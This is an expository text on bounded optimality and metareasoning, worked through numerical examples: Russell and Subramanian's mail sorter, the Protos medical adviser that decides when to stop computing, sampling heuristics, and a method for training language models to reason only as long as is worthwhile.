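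| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Average quality in hand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (0.2 × 8) / 10 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 | (0.5 × 5) / 10 | 0.25 |
| C | 7 | (0.7 × 3) / 10 | 0.21 |
| A, B | 2, 7 | (0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 3) / 10 | 0.25 |
| A, C | 2, 9 | (0.2 × 7 + 0.7 × 1) / 10 | 0.21 |
| B, C | 5, 12 | (0.5 × 5) / 10 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C | 2, 7, 14 | (0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 3) / 10 | 0.25 |

Other orders can't do better, because once B has finished, the agent would ignore A's recommendation. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal program that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality.

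Four programs tie for the highest value, 0.25. Two of them run C last, where it never finishes in time, so they behave exactly as they would without C. The real tie is between B alone and A followed by B. Running A first gives the agent an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 5, when it would otherwise have nothing, for a gain of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. It also delays B by two seconds, during which the agent has 0.2 instead of 0.5, for a loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If A's quality were 0.25, A followed by B would win with 0.275.

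Several programs may be bounded-optimal, and they may behave differently on a given occasion. Russell (2017) allows for this in *Defining Intelligence* when he describes the goal as one program or a small class of equivalent ones.

Other deadlines separate the programs more clearly. If the deadline is either 4 or 9 seconds, with equal probability, A followed by C always has an answer ready and scores (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45, while no other program in the table scores more than 0.35. If the deadline were always 6.5 seconds, the average of the two, B alone would be best, so the quick procedure, A, is worth running only because the agent doesn't know how long it has.

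### The simulated sorter

The same problem comes up in a post office, where a sorting machine scans the address on each letter, reads the zip code and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has chosen a bin, it jams. A more accurate neural network takes longer, and the time until the next letter varies. A real system from 1992 used a single neural network on a chip, and Russell and Subramanian ask whether a sequence of networks would do better.

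In their simulation, a correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a missorted one 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no time. It gets a signal when the next letter is due, so it can always reject the current letter in time and never jams. They assume that a network running for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which gives about 59% after one second, 93% after three and 99% after five. They have 40 networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds.

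Trying every sequence would be slow. Even if the networks always run in order of quality, each of the 40 can be in or out, which makes more than a trillion sequences. Russell and Subramanian instead use dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences out of the best shorter ones. Suppose the designer takes the best sequence ending in procedure k and adds procedure i, which would finish at time t. The addition raises quality from q_k to q_i only if the deadline is later than t, so the sequence's value rises by (q_i − q_k) times the probability of that. In the earlier example, A alone is worth 0.16, and adding B, which finishes at second 7, contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. For 40 networks, the calculation takes on the order of a million steps.

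Russell and Subramanian compare four policies:

- the bounded-optimal sequence;
- the best single network;
- the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters, which they call the 50% rule;
- the network that will finish in time for 90% of letters.

Each policy can fall back on rejecting the letter.

The optimal sequence and the best single network both achieve their highest utility per second at about six letters a minute, where the sequence achieves about 7% more on the same hardware. When letters come more slowly, the sequence's advantage comes from rejecting fewer of them, because a short network has usually produced an answer even if a longer one gets interrupted. When letters come every few seconds, a few short networks are better than one longer one.

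Each of the two rules of thumb works well only for some average gaps between letters. The 50% rule matches the best single network when the gap is at most two seconds, but does far worse when it exceeds five. The 90% rule does badly when the gap is three seconds or less and matches the best single network above four. An engineer who had tested either rule at only one arrival rate might think it sensible.

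Russell and Subramanian also keep the average gap at 20 seconds and vary how widely the gaps spread around it. As the spread grows, the sequence's performance hardly changes, but its lead over the best single network increases. This agrees with the example of the 4-second and 9-second deadlines. They suggest that a bounded agent in a realistic environment should have a range of default responses, from crude to sophisticated.

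The 7% depends on an assumed accuracy curve, so it isn't an estimate of what a real post office would gain. "Provably" optimal here means only the best among fixed sequences of the given procedures, because the authors define the architecture so that it can run nothing else. A real chip could run a program that checks the first network's confidence and stops early on a clearly printed address. Such a program might well beat every fixed sequence, but the theorems don't cover it. Anyone who claims that an agent is bounded-optimal therefore has to say which programs it was compared with.

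### Optimal for which machine, and in which world?

A program that is optimal on one machine may be a bad choice on another. Bounded optimality is a standard for programs, so the best choice can depend on the machine even though the right answer to a question usually doesn't depend on who is answering it. If a faster chip ran all three procedures in half the time, C would take 3.5 seconds and meet a 4-second deadline, so the designer should replace A with C.

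The dependence on environments causes more trouble, because V averages over the environments the agent might face and somebody has to supply the probabilities. A designer who believes that every deadline is 8 seconds will choose C. If the deadlines are actually 6 seconds, C never finishes and the agent scores nothing, whereas B would have scored 0.5 each time. This is model misspecification again, but here the designer has the wrong model. The sorter's steady performance when gaps vary doesn't protect it from this, because an optimal sequence is by definition tuned to the distribution it faces.

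The standard becomes trivial if the set of environments is too narrow. Consider Savage's bettor, who can win a prize by naming a remote digit of π. Suppose the only environment is a bet on the millionth digit, which is 5 if we count the initial 3. Then the bounded-optimal program prints "5" without computing anything, and it always wins. But nobody could have written it without computing the digit or looking it up, and the standard doesn't count that work.

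Widening the set fixes this. A machine with 8 megabytes could store at most about 20 million digits of π. If the bet might concern any of the first trillion digits, no program on that machine can store all the answers, so the best one needs a policy for when to compute and when to turn down the bet. In a related footnote, Russell and Subramanian say that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide when the designer builds an agent for one decision in one situation. Bounded optimality adds something new only for agents that will face many different problems with one program.

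### Finding the best program

Even when the machine and the environments are fixed, finding the optimal program may be as hard as the task the program is meant to do. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) cites arguments that this is often the case, and work suggesting that evolution can't be relied on to find the optimum either, because the search is just as intractable for natural selection. Russell and Subramanian said that a best chess program exists for a small computer, but they could not name it.

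The difficulty is slight for the sorter, because a designer does about a million steps of arithmetic once and the machine then sorts letters for years. That much computation would be absurd for a single letter but is negligible when spread over all of them. This argument doesn't apply to metalevel rationality, which requires a fresh optimization for every decision while the letter is waiting. The argument also depends on conditions staying roughly the same. If the mix of letters changes every hour, someone has to keep redoing the design.

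Designers usually won't know the qualities in advance, either. Russell and Subramanian show that a program assembled from learned procedures can still be close to optimal. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, then the finished program is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the optimum. The estimation error counts twice because designers might overrate the program they choose and underrate a better one. These error bounds hold with high probability, given enough training examples.

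Russell and Subramanian expected strict optimality to be out of reach for richer kinds of program, so they also define a weaker standard. They borrow the idea from complexity theory, which distinguishes a sorting algorithm that takes n log n steps from one that takes n² but ignores constant factors. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant k, l running on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. The worst-case version requires this for the least favorable environment at each level of complexity, once the environments are complex enough. The average-case version compares expected values instead. A program that meets either version is basically sound and at worst needs a faster computer. This guarantee means little if k is a million, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless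 k were enormous."

Loosening the standard makes it possible to build a single program that works under any kind of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian build this universal program by running the best program for a known deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. None of procedures A, B and C fits into 1 second, A is best for both 2 and 4, and C is best for 8, so the universal program runs A twice and then C.

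On a machine four times as fast, A finishes after 0.5 seconds, the second A after 1 second and C after 2.75 seconds. From 0.5 seconds on, the agent always has an answer at least as good as it would get from running A and B on the original machine. With the deadline uniformly distributed over 10 seconds, its value is about 0.55, compared with 0.25.

The factor of four comes from the doubling. Suppose the deadline turns out to be t seconds. Some program in the series was designed for a known deadline of at least t but less than 2t, so it is at least as good as anything that could finish within t. Because the deadlines double, that program and all the earlier ones together take less than 4t seconds. A machine four times as fast gets through them within t. (If the pieces are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the speedup has to be larger.)

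Comparing the universal program on a fast machine with its rivals on a slow one favors the universal program. Further arithmetic on the example allows a fairer comparison, with all programs on the same machine. On the fast machine, the best program for this deadline distribution scores about 0.58, and the universal program scores only about 4% lower. On the original machine, the universal program finishes A twice and never finishes C, so it scores 0.16, when the best possible score is 0.25. In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on the faster machine sorts more letters more accurately than the optimal sequences on the original one, at every arrival rate tested. That confirms the theorem, but a post office with a fixed hardware budget would still need to know the arrival rate to choose the best program.

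The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops at the signal. If the result instead loses a fixed amount of value each second, the designer has to give the program a target quality at which to stop, which Russell and Subramanian call an aspiration level. This is Simon's satisficing, and as with the house seller, someone must still work out the right target.

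A designer can use the standard without finding an optimum of either kind. Icard writes the value of a program π as its performance minus the cost of the resources it uses:

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

Icard calls a program resource rational to the extent that V(π) is high. Two engineers can compare their programs by running them on the same letters and seeing which scores higher, even if neither knows what the best program looks like. Icard's separate cost term helps when the hardware has other uses. In the mail sorter, slow thinking already lowers the score by causing rejected letters, so subtracting a cost for it would count it twice. If the same chip also had to print labels, each second spent reading would delay the printing, and the cost term could account for that.

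### When the best program makes a bad choice

Suppose the sorter runs A and then B, and the deadline comes after 6 seconds. B is still running, so the sorter acts on A's answer, worth 0.2. If it had started with B, it would have had an answer worth 0.5. This isn't a serious criticism of the sorter, since it couldn't have known when the deadline would come, and perfectly rational agents have bad luck too.

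The case is harder when the agent had all the information it needed. Cherniak's Smith knew that flames ignite gasoline and still held a lit match to the tank. A program that searches only the most relevant part of memory will occasionally do something like this, but it might be the best program for a memory as large and slow as Smith's. If so, should we call his act rational?

Ethics has a similar dispute. Act utilitarians judge each act by its consequences, while rule utilitarians judge general rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow those rules. Critics of rule utilitarianism ask why anyone should obey a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. Russell and Subramanian mention the parallel, but note that the philosophers who moved from acts to rules were worried about conflicts between individuals and society, not about computation.

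Bounded optimality has a good answer to the critics' question: the best program already makes any exception that is plain enough for the agent to notice with little computation. Suppose an extra safety check lowers utility by 0.01 per decision and prevents a mistake that would lower it by 0.5. If the mistake would occur once in 100 decisions, the check prevents an average loss of only 0.005, so the best program omits it. If the mistake would occur once in 20, the check prevents an average loss of 0.025, so the best program includes it. People with Smith's kind of memory would almost certainly do better overall if they always paused before lighting a match near fuel, because the check takes a second and the mistake is fatal. His act therefore still counts as evidence of a bad program.

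That kind of reasoning can also be too forgiving. Russell observes that many researchers now reinterpret human errors as the products of a program well designed for human hardware, and that they can show this if they make enough assumptions. He doesn't think evolution has found the best way to configure a brain, and says that much of what people do is an evolutionary accident. Icard shares some of the worry, because if a theorist could freely choose the penalties for using resources in each case, any behavior would come out as optimal. But he points out that when theorists measure a resource such as time or energy, they apply the same trade-off between that resource and performance to every program they compare, which leaves much less room to explain away errors.

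Judging programs also matters when agents interact. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can reach a mostly cooperative equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where unbounded players would always defect.

### The designer and the agent

An agent in the middle of a decision might object that bounded optimality only identifies the program it should have been given, when it needs to know what to do now. Russell accepts this consequence. He imagines an agent asking what it is supposed to do when it can't calculate what it is supposed to do, and says the question has no answer, because the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. One can ask only which configuration would do best, on average, over the problems the agent will meet.

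That goes further than he needs to. Icard grants that, in a real sense, a chess player with a winning strategy ought to play it even if nobody knows what it is. We can also call Smith's act a mistake without knowing anything about the alternatives to his program. Russell's argument does establish that a bounded agent can't use such judgments as instructions. An engineer who sees a chess program lose its queen will call the move bad and then change the program, since there is no way to change the move alone.

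Icard relies more on the outside standpoint. On his view, V(π) belongs to an assessor who looks at the agent and its situation from outside. The agent doesn't have to represent V(π) or try to maximize it. This lets him answer several familiar objections. One is that optimizing over one's own thinking starts the kind of regress that Cherniak described, but the assessor doesn't use up the agent's time. Another is that people often do worse when they try to be optimal than when they follow a simple heuristic. Icard replies that this is a claim that one program has a higher value than another, so it is consistent with the framework. In some situations the correct assessment is that the agent shouldn't deliberate at all.

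He still thinks the assessment can help a deliberator in a limited way, since she may be able to develop better habits of mind before the next problem arrives. A chess player who keeps losing on time can resolve to spend no more than a minute on routine moves. She is then acting as the designer of her later self, and she doesn't need to reconsider the rule at every move. But if she can see a better move without further thought, the rule gives her no reason to play a worse one.

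The designer and the agent no longer have separate jobs when an agent redesigns itself. Russell and Subramanian's theorems keep learning outside the agent, and they leave learning inside it as an open problem. They expect that an agent whose program is too small won't settle into a stable optimum and will have to keep rewriting itself as its program becomes obsolete. Searching for a better program then takes time away from the task. The definition still applies, because the machine also has a finite set of self-modifying programs, and one of them does best. But that program can't rely on a designer to have worked out every stopping time in advance, so it needs a quick way to estimate, while running, whether another second of thought is worth the delay.

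## An emergency-medicine adviser that decides when to stop computing

Around 1990, Eric Horvitz and others at Stanford built Protos, a program that makes such estimates in medical emergencies. It advises a doctor choosing between two treatments, weighing the benefit of a better-informed choice against the harm of keeping the patient waiting. Gershman and colleagues, including Horvitz, illustrate it with a patient who suddenly has trouble breathing. An algorithm keeps narrowing the bounds on the probability of a serious condition, while Protos estimates what further narrowing would be worth. When that estimate falls to zero, Protos stops the computation and recommends a treatment.

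*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) reported the original run. The doctor had to decide whether to put the patient on a mechanical ventilator, which is itself dangerous. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and advised against it, as a complete analysis would have done. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful, Protos ran for 40 seconds, by which time it had proved that no further computation could change its advice.

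### Two treatments and a threshold

Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, gives the numbers for a different emergency. A patient has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The doctor has narrowed the cause to heart failure or low blood volume. The usual treatment for heart failure removes fluid from the body and the treatment for low blood volume adds it, so the wrong choice can kill the patient. The four possible outcomes have these utilities if treatment starts at once:

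| | Patient has heart failure | Patient has low blood volume |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat for heart failure** | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Treat for low blood volume** | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Horvitz and Rutledge explain how to obtain such numbers by asking someone to compare each outcome with a gamble between instant, painless death and carrying on as if the emergency had never happened. An outcome has a utility of 0.20 if the person considers it as good as a gamble with a 0.20 chance of carrying on and a 0.80 chance of death.

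If p is the probability of heart failure, treating for it has an expected gain of 0.15 × p and an expected loss of 0.60 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.8, so the doctor should treat for heart failure only if p is above that. The threshold changes as time passes. In one version of the case, each second of delay reduces the value of correctly treating heart failure by about 0.1% and the value of correctly treating low blood volume by 0.01%.

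Protos gets p from a Bayesian network of 37 variables. Loops in the network make exact inference slow, so the algorithm picks a few variables that would break every loop if their values were known. It then solves the network separately for each combination of those values, starting with the most probable. The chosen variables have 108 combinations of values, and each takes 8 seconds to solve. Suppose, to simplify, that the combinations solved so far cover 60% of the total probability and contribute 0.5 to the probability of heart failure. The other 40% must contribute between 0 and 0.4, so p lies between 0.5 and 0.9. In a typical run on this network, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds.

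### The value of a computation

A computation is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change the decision. Its value is the expected improvement in the final choice, minus what the computation costs. For a computation c, the formula is

VOC(c) = E[ max EU(a | result of c) ] − max EU(a) − cost(c)

where each "max" picks the best available act a. The first term averages over the results the computation might have, and the second is the value of acting now.

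Suppose act A is worth 10, and act B is worth either 0 or 16 with equal probability. B has an expected value of 8, so an agent that must act now chooses A and gets 10. If a computation can settle what B is worth, then half the time the agent learns that B is worth 16 and switches to it, and otherwise it stays with A. It gets 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13 on average. This is 3 more than it gets without computing, so the agent should run the computation if the time and resources it uses are worth less than 3.

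A less reliable computation is worth less, and may be worth nothing. If it gives the right answer about B three times out of four, a favorable result raises B's expected value to 12 and an unfavorable one lowers it to 4. The agent then gets 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 on average, so the computation is worth 1. If it is right only 60% of the time, a favorable result raises B's expected value to 9.6, which is still below A's 10. The agent chooses A whatever the result, so the computation is worth nothing even though it provides some information about B.

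Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the quantity in a way that suits emergencies. They let the utilities of the outcomes fall with time instead of subtracting a separate penalty, so they calculate E[max EU] for acts taken later.

In the heart case, with p between 0.5 and 0.9, Protos assumes every value in the range is equally likely. The midpoint is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the best immediate act is to treat for low blood volume. Learning p exactly would change that only if p were above the threshold, and by the utilities in the table, it would raise expected utility by about 0.009. But the complete analysis takes 865 seconds. In that time, the value of correctly treating low blood volume drops by about 8%. The chance that the patient has low blood volume is 0.3, so the delay lowers expected utility by about 0.025,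 more than the analysis would add.

Protos only has to decide whether to continue for one more short period. Another 36 seconds would shrink the gap from 0.4 to 0.2. The new midpoint would be between 0.6 and 0.8, which is never above the threshold. Continuing would delay treatment without changing the choice, so the value of those 36 seconds is negative.

### What Protos gained

To judge Protos's advice, Horvitz later calculated the exact probabilities and used them to value each choice at the time Protos made it. He compared this value with that of waiting for the complete analysis, and with that of having an imaginary computer complete the analysis instantly.

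| Case | Protos stops after | Protos | Complete analysis | Instant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure or low blood volume, high pressure in the veins | 9 seconds | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| The same two conditions, normal pressure in the veins | 89 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Heart failure or pneumonia, delay very costly | 25 seconds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Heart failure or pneumonia, delay less costly | nearly the whole analysis | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

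In the first case, Protos did as well as the instant computer after solving one of the 108 subproblems. In the second, it recommended treating for low blood volume, whereas an instant analysis would have recommended treating for heart failure, but its choice was still better than waiting for the complete analysis. In the last case, the probability stayed so close to the threshold that Protos gained nothing by monitoring itself.

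These results show that stopping early can help, but they overstate the benefit. Horvitz says he assumed higher stakes and faster harm from delay than most medical situations involve, because the available networks were otherwise too small to need this kind of control. Horvitz and Rutledge also point out that other algorithms could solve these networks exactly in less time than the one in Protos needed, so the 865-second analysis was a weak baseline. A simpler rule, running until both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, would also have achieved part of the gain, scoring only 0.01 less than Protos in the second case.

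The harm from delay affected Protos's stopping time in ways that are hard to guess. In a case from Horvitz and Rutledge, Protos computed for 115 seconds. When they lowered the patient's blood pressure in the case, the value of treating heart failure halved in about 87 seconds instead of nearly 12 minutes, and Protos stopped after 30 seconds. But greater urgency can also lengthen the computation. When Horvitz doubled the rate at which delay harmed a heart-failure patient in the second case of the table, Protos ran for 113 seconds instead of 89. The threshold had moved along with the bounds, so the choice stayed close for longer.

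### Deciding how long to decide

I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1952. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of how much time and effort the reasoning takes, while Type II rationality takes that time and effort into account. By the Type II standard, a doctor who treats the first patient after 9 seconds does better than one who spends 14 minutes working out the exact probability.

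But working out the value of a computation also takes computation, so applying this standard leads to the regress that Cherniak described. Savage suspected this paradox when he asked whether decision theory could account for the effort of thinking.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, raises Savage's question for economists, who often explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure available. If choosing the best act is too hard, choosing the best procedure may be too hard as well.

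In Lipman's example, someone chooses between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. They know the number and the rule but not whether the number is prime, so they face logical uncertainty. They could also try to find out with a calculator, which adds a third option. If they don't know whether the calculator can handle the number, they could buy a book of algorithms to find out, which adds a fourth.

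Lipman keeps enlarging the set of options in this way and proves that the process reaches a fixed point, a set that already contains every way the person has of resolving their uncertainty about the options in it. An infinite sequence of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on may not reach this point, but a longer, "transfinite" sequence always does. An economist can then consistently assume that the person takes the option they perceive as best, because no further level remains at which they might choose badly.

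Only the economist has to work through all these levels, when building the model. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is little help in designing a machine, because the perceptions of the person being modelled may be wildly wrong. Someone who is certain for no reason that the number is prime will take the $100 without computing anything, and will still have chosen the best option as they see it.

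Horvitz answers that the regress is a problem only if deciding how long to think is about as hard as the original problem, and he sees no reason why it must be. Suppose a program spends 10 seconds on a problem, 1 second deciding how to spend those 10, a tenth of a second deciding how to spend that 1, and so on. Even with infinitely many levels, the total is just over 11 seconds. Real programs stop after one or two levels. Protos uses a short formula to estimate the value of its next step, and counts the time this takes as part of the delay.

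Horvitz accepts that somebody still has to decide where to stop without calculating whether it is the right place. A program that monitors its own reasoning relies on an unstated judgment that the monitoring is worth the time it takes, and in Protos the designer made that judgment. The designer can check it by comparing the program's results with those of a program without the monitor, and the same test would apply under bounded optimality.

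### Looking one step ahead, or further

Protos estimates the value of its next computation as if it would have to act immediately afterwards. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the same shortcut for game-playing and other search programs, and set out its assumptions in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). The estimate takes little computing because the program considers only the possible results of one computation. But the shortcut fails when it would take several computations together to change the choice.

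Suppose act A is worth 10, and act B is worth 18 if two independent facts both hold and nothing otherwise. Each fact has a probability of 0.5, and checking either one subtracts 0.5 from the agent's payoff. B's expected value is 4.5. If the first fact holds, B's expected value rises only to 9, so the agent would still choose A. The value of the first check on a one-step estimate is therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the agent stops.

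The one-step agent is wrong to stop at once. If the first fact holds, checking the second gives the agent 18 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 14, or 13.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the check. If the first fact fails, the agent takes A and gets 10. Starting the checks is therefore worth 0.5 × 13.5 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 11.25, which is 1.25 more than the agent gets by stopping at once.

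Protos had this problem. Horvitz and Rutledge found cases where the estimated value dropped to zero or below and later became positive again. They had the program look two or more steps ahead, but in the second case in the table, the value rose again at about 120 seconds, too far ahead for Protos to detect from 89 seconds.

A program can also compute for too long. It can estimate at every step that one more step is worthwhile, and continue while the patient gets steadily worse. Each estimate might be reasonable on its own, but the program never adds up the time it has already lost. It needs a better estimate of how long the uncertainty is likely to last. It should not try to recover the lost time, since no later choice can do so.

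The complete solution is to treat thinking as a sequence of decisions. Nicholas Hay and colleagues formalize this in *Selecting Computations* (2012). At each point the agent has some state of belief b, and can either act or pay for a computation that leads to a new state b′. The value of being in state b is

V(b) = max { max EU(a | b), max over c of ( E[V(b′)] − cost(c) ) }

An agent solves this by working backwards from the last possible computation, as in the calculation with two facts. The formula also sets an upper limit on how much computation is worthwhile. Perfect information about B in the first example was worth 3, so if each computation reduces utility by 0.5, the best policy performs at most six computations on average.

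However, the calculation grows very quickly with the number of facts. Each fact can be known to be true, known to be false or unknown, so 20 facts give 3²⁰ states of belief, or about 3.5 billion. Finding the best way to think can then take far longer than the thinking itself, so the exact version is mainly useful for small problems or for testing how much worse a faster rule does.

### Policies worked out in advance

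A designer can also do the demanding calculation beforehand and give the machine a simple rule, as Russell and Subramanian did for their mail sorter. Horvitz suggests rules that respond to a few easily observed features of a problem. They won't be ideal for every case, but they take almost no computation to apply. Protos could skip its analysis and give an immediate "reflex" response.

Gershman and colleagues think that animals use both methods. An animal new to a task tends to plan, which takes effort but adapts quickly if something changes. After long training, it relies on stored estimates of what each act is worth, which are usually accurate by then, so planning would add little. But if an experimenter pairs the food reward with illness, moderately trained animals change their behavior, while extensively trained animals keep working for food they no longer want. How well a rule for choosing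 between the methods works depends on how well its designer, or evolution, anticipated the situations that come up.

All of these methods fit what Gershman and colleagues call computational rationality. On this view, intelligent agents aim to maximize expected utility. Since the exact calculation is usually intractable, they use approximations that include the time and other resources used for computing in what they maximize. A designer, evolution or the agent's own metareasoning can fit the approximation to the agent's needs. The idea is broader than bounded optimality because it doesn't require the agent's program to be the best one its machine could run. Gershman and colleagues hope it will unify the study of minds, brains and machines, but say that a unifying theory mostly has yet to be developed.

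### When one sample is enough

One common approximation is to imagine a few possible situations, drawn at random according to their probabilities, and choose the action that would be best in most of them. People's judgments often seem to rest on only a few such samples. Edward Vul and colleagues argue in *One and Done?* (2014) that using so few may be the best use of a person's time.

A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose someone faces a long series of choices between two options, earning a point for each right answer. For each choice, the evidence gives the first option a probability of being right that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who always picks the more probable option is right 75% of the time. Someone who draws an odd number of samples, k, and goes with the majority is right with an average probability of 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)). If each sample takes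 a second, the results depend on how long it takes to carry out a choice.

| Samples | Average accuracy | Points per hour, 10 seconds to act | Points per hour, 1,000 seconds to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50.0% | 180 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 218 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 194 | 2.51 |
| 17 | 73.7% | 98 | 2.61 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 24 | 2.44 |

The first sample provides two thirds of the improvement that sampling can give. If drawing a sample takes one second and acting takes 10, a person who stops after one sample makes more mistakes per choice but gets through more choices in the same time, and so earns the most points. One sample is best whenever acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. If acting takes 1,000 seconds, 17 samples are best, because the extra 16 seconds of thought add little to the total time.

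This argument assumes that all the choices have similar stakes. Suppose a shortcut gains a driver 1 point but has a 1% chance of a crash that loses 1,000. The expected loss from a crash is 10 points, so the shortcut isn't worth taking. A driver who imagines only one outcome will picture a safe trip 99 times out of 100 and take the shortcut.

One remedy is to sample high-stakes outcomes more often. Gershman and colleagues cite a study by Falk Lieder, Ming Hsu and Tom Griffiths that found people overestimate the frequency of very stressful events such as fatal accidents. If a person can consider only a few possibilities, oversampling the extreme ones can lead to better decisions, though it also makes those events seem more frequent than they are.

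Small samples also explain some comprehension errors. "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped" means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped, but most readers take "brought" as the main verb and get stuck at "tripped". A program that keeps only 20 samples of possible readings often drops the correct but unlikely one early, and then has no correct reading left at the last word.

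### Can a cost explain any mistake?

Lieder and Griffiths turned this style of explanation into a general method in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). The researcher first specifies the problem a person is solving, then the mental operations the person can use and how much time and effort each takes. The researcher then works out which strategy best balances accuracy against time and effort, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

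The last step brings back the complaint that a theorist who can freely choose how much time or effort a computation takes can make any behavior look rational. For example, if someone draws 17 samples, the theorist can always say that sampling must take that person little time or effort.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that a single experiment can't refute their method, because it is a way of producing models, but can refute each model. They want independent evidence to constrain, as far as possible, the operations a model assumes and the resources those operations use. They also require the model to predict behavior that the researcher didn't use to build it. Icard answers the same complaint in a similar way.

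Research on anchoring provides an example of such a test. People who estimate a number usually stay too close to their starting number. Lieder and colleagues explain this by proposing that people adjust their estimate in small steps and stop when another step would not be worth the time. In *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018), they separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. As they had predicted, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher.

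That result is evidence that people respond to the cost of thinking, since the experimenters set the costs and the participants' behavior changed with them. It is weaker evidence that people respond optimally. Someone who simply hurries when time is short would change in the same direction, so the theorist also has to predict the size of the change. Optimality also depends on which strategies are available, since a person who adjusts in small steps and stops at the ideal moment may still do much worse than someone who uses a better method.

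## Language models that choose how long to reason

Protos used a formula to decide when to stop. A language model has no such formula built in, but its developers can train it to usually stop at a sensible point.

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that answers immediately can do only a little work on the question. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens long, and then answers. Developers can also sample several answers in parallel and take the most common one, or let the model call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. A model that works through a task with tools, called an agent, may make dozens of calls in a row, reprocessing the whole history of earlier calls each time.

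### Who sets the amount

Many products let the user choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar labels cover quite different mechanisms. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions. Qwen3 cuts off its reasoning at a fixed budget. Kimi K3's developers penalized it in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem, counting the text of its tool calls as well as its reasoning.

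Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, comes closest to having an explicit penalty for reasoning longer. A message sets its effort level, and Raschka notes that the developer penalized it for each token during training. The developer also chooses the level for users who don't specify one. The software described in Thinking Machines Lab's documentation defaults to 0.9, which counts as high.

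Another option is a router, a program that decides from the question whether the model should reason at all. The developer can also train the model itself to reason longer on some questions than on others. Of these options, training is the closest to Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, because the designer does the optimization once, in advance.

### Rewarding answers and charging for length

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training method on the value of computation. Suppose x is a question, y its correct answer and z a chain of reasoning. The chain's reward is

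R(z) = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The last term is a penalty of γ per token.

In each round of training, the model writes four chains for every question, and the developer keeps the chains whose reward is above the average for that question. When a program can check the answers, the developer can also discard every chain that led to a wrong answer. The developer then trains the model to imitate the remaining chains and uses the new model to write the chains for the next round. De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds.

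Suppose a model has a 0.10 chance of answering a question correctly without reasoning, and γ is 0.01. Its four chains might look like this:

| Chain | Tokens | Chance of correct answer | Gain in log probability | Charge for length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.50 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 1.00 | −1.69 |

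The average reward is −0.15, so the method keeps chains 1 and 2. It discards chain 3, which has the best chance of a correct answer, because the extra 130 tokens raise that chance only from 0.80 to 0.90.

De Sabbata and colleagues tested this on two small Llama models from 2024, using questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared it with STaR, an earlier method that selects reasoning chains only by whether they reach the correct answer. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 171 tokens and scored 50.1 for accuracy, compared with 223 tokens and 47.4 with STaR. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 146 tokens and scored 63.5, compared with 215 and 61.9. Only the differences in token use exceed the margin of error.

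It is less clear whether the models had learned to be selective or only to be brief. With the length penalty, the smaller model wrote half as much on questions it could already answer without reasoning as it did on the others, compared with about a third less under STaR. The larger model wrote 36% less on the easy questions under both methods. The penalty therefore shortened the larger model's reasoning on all questions without making it more selective.

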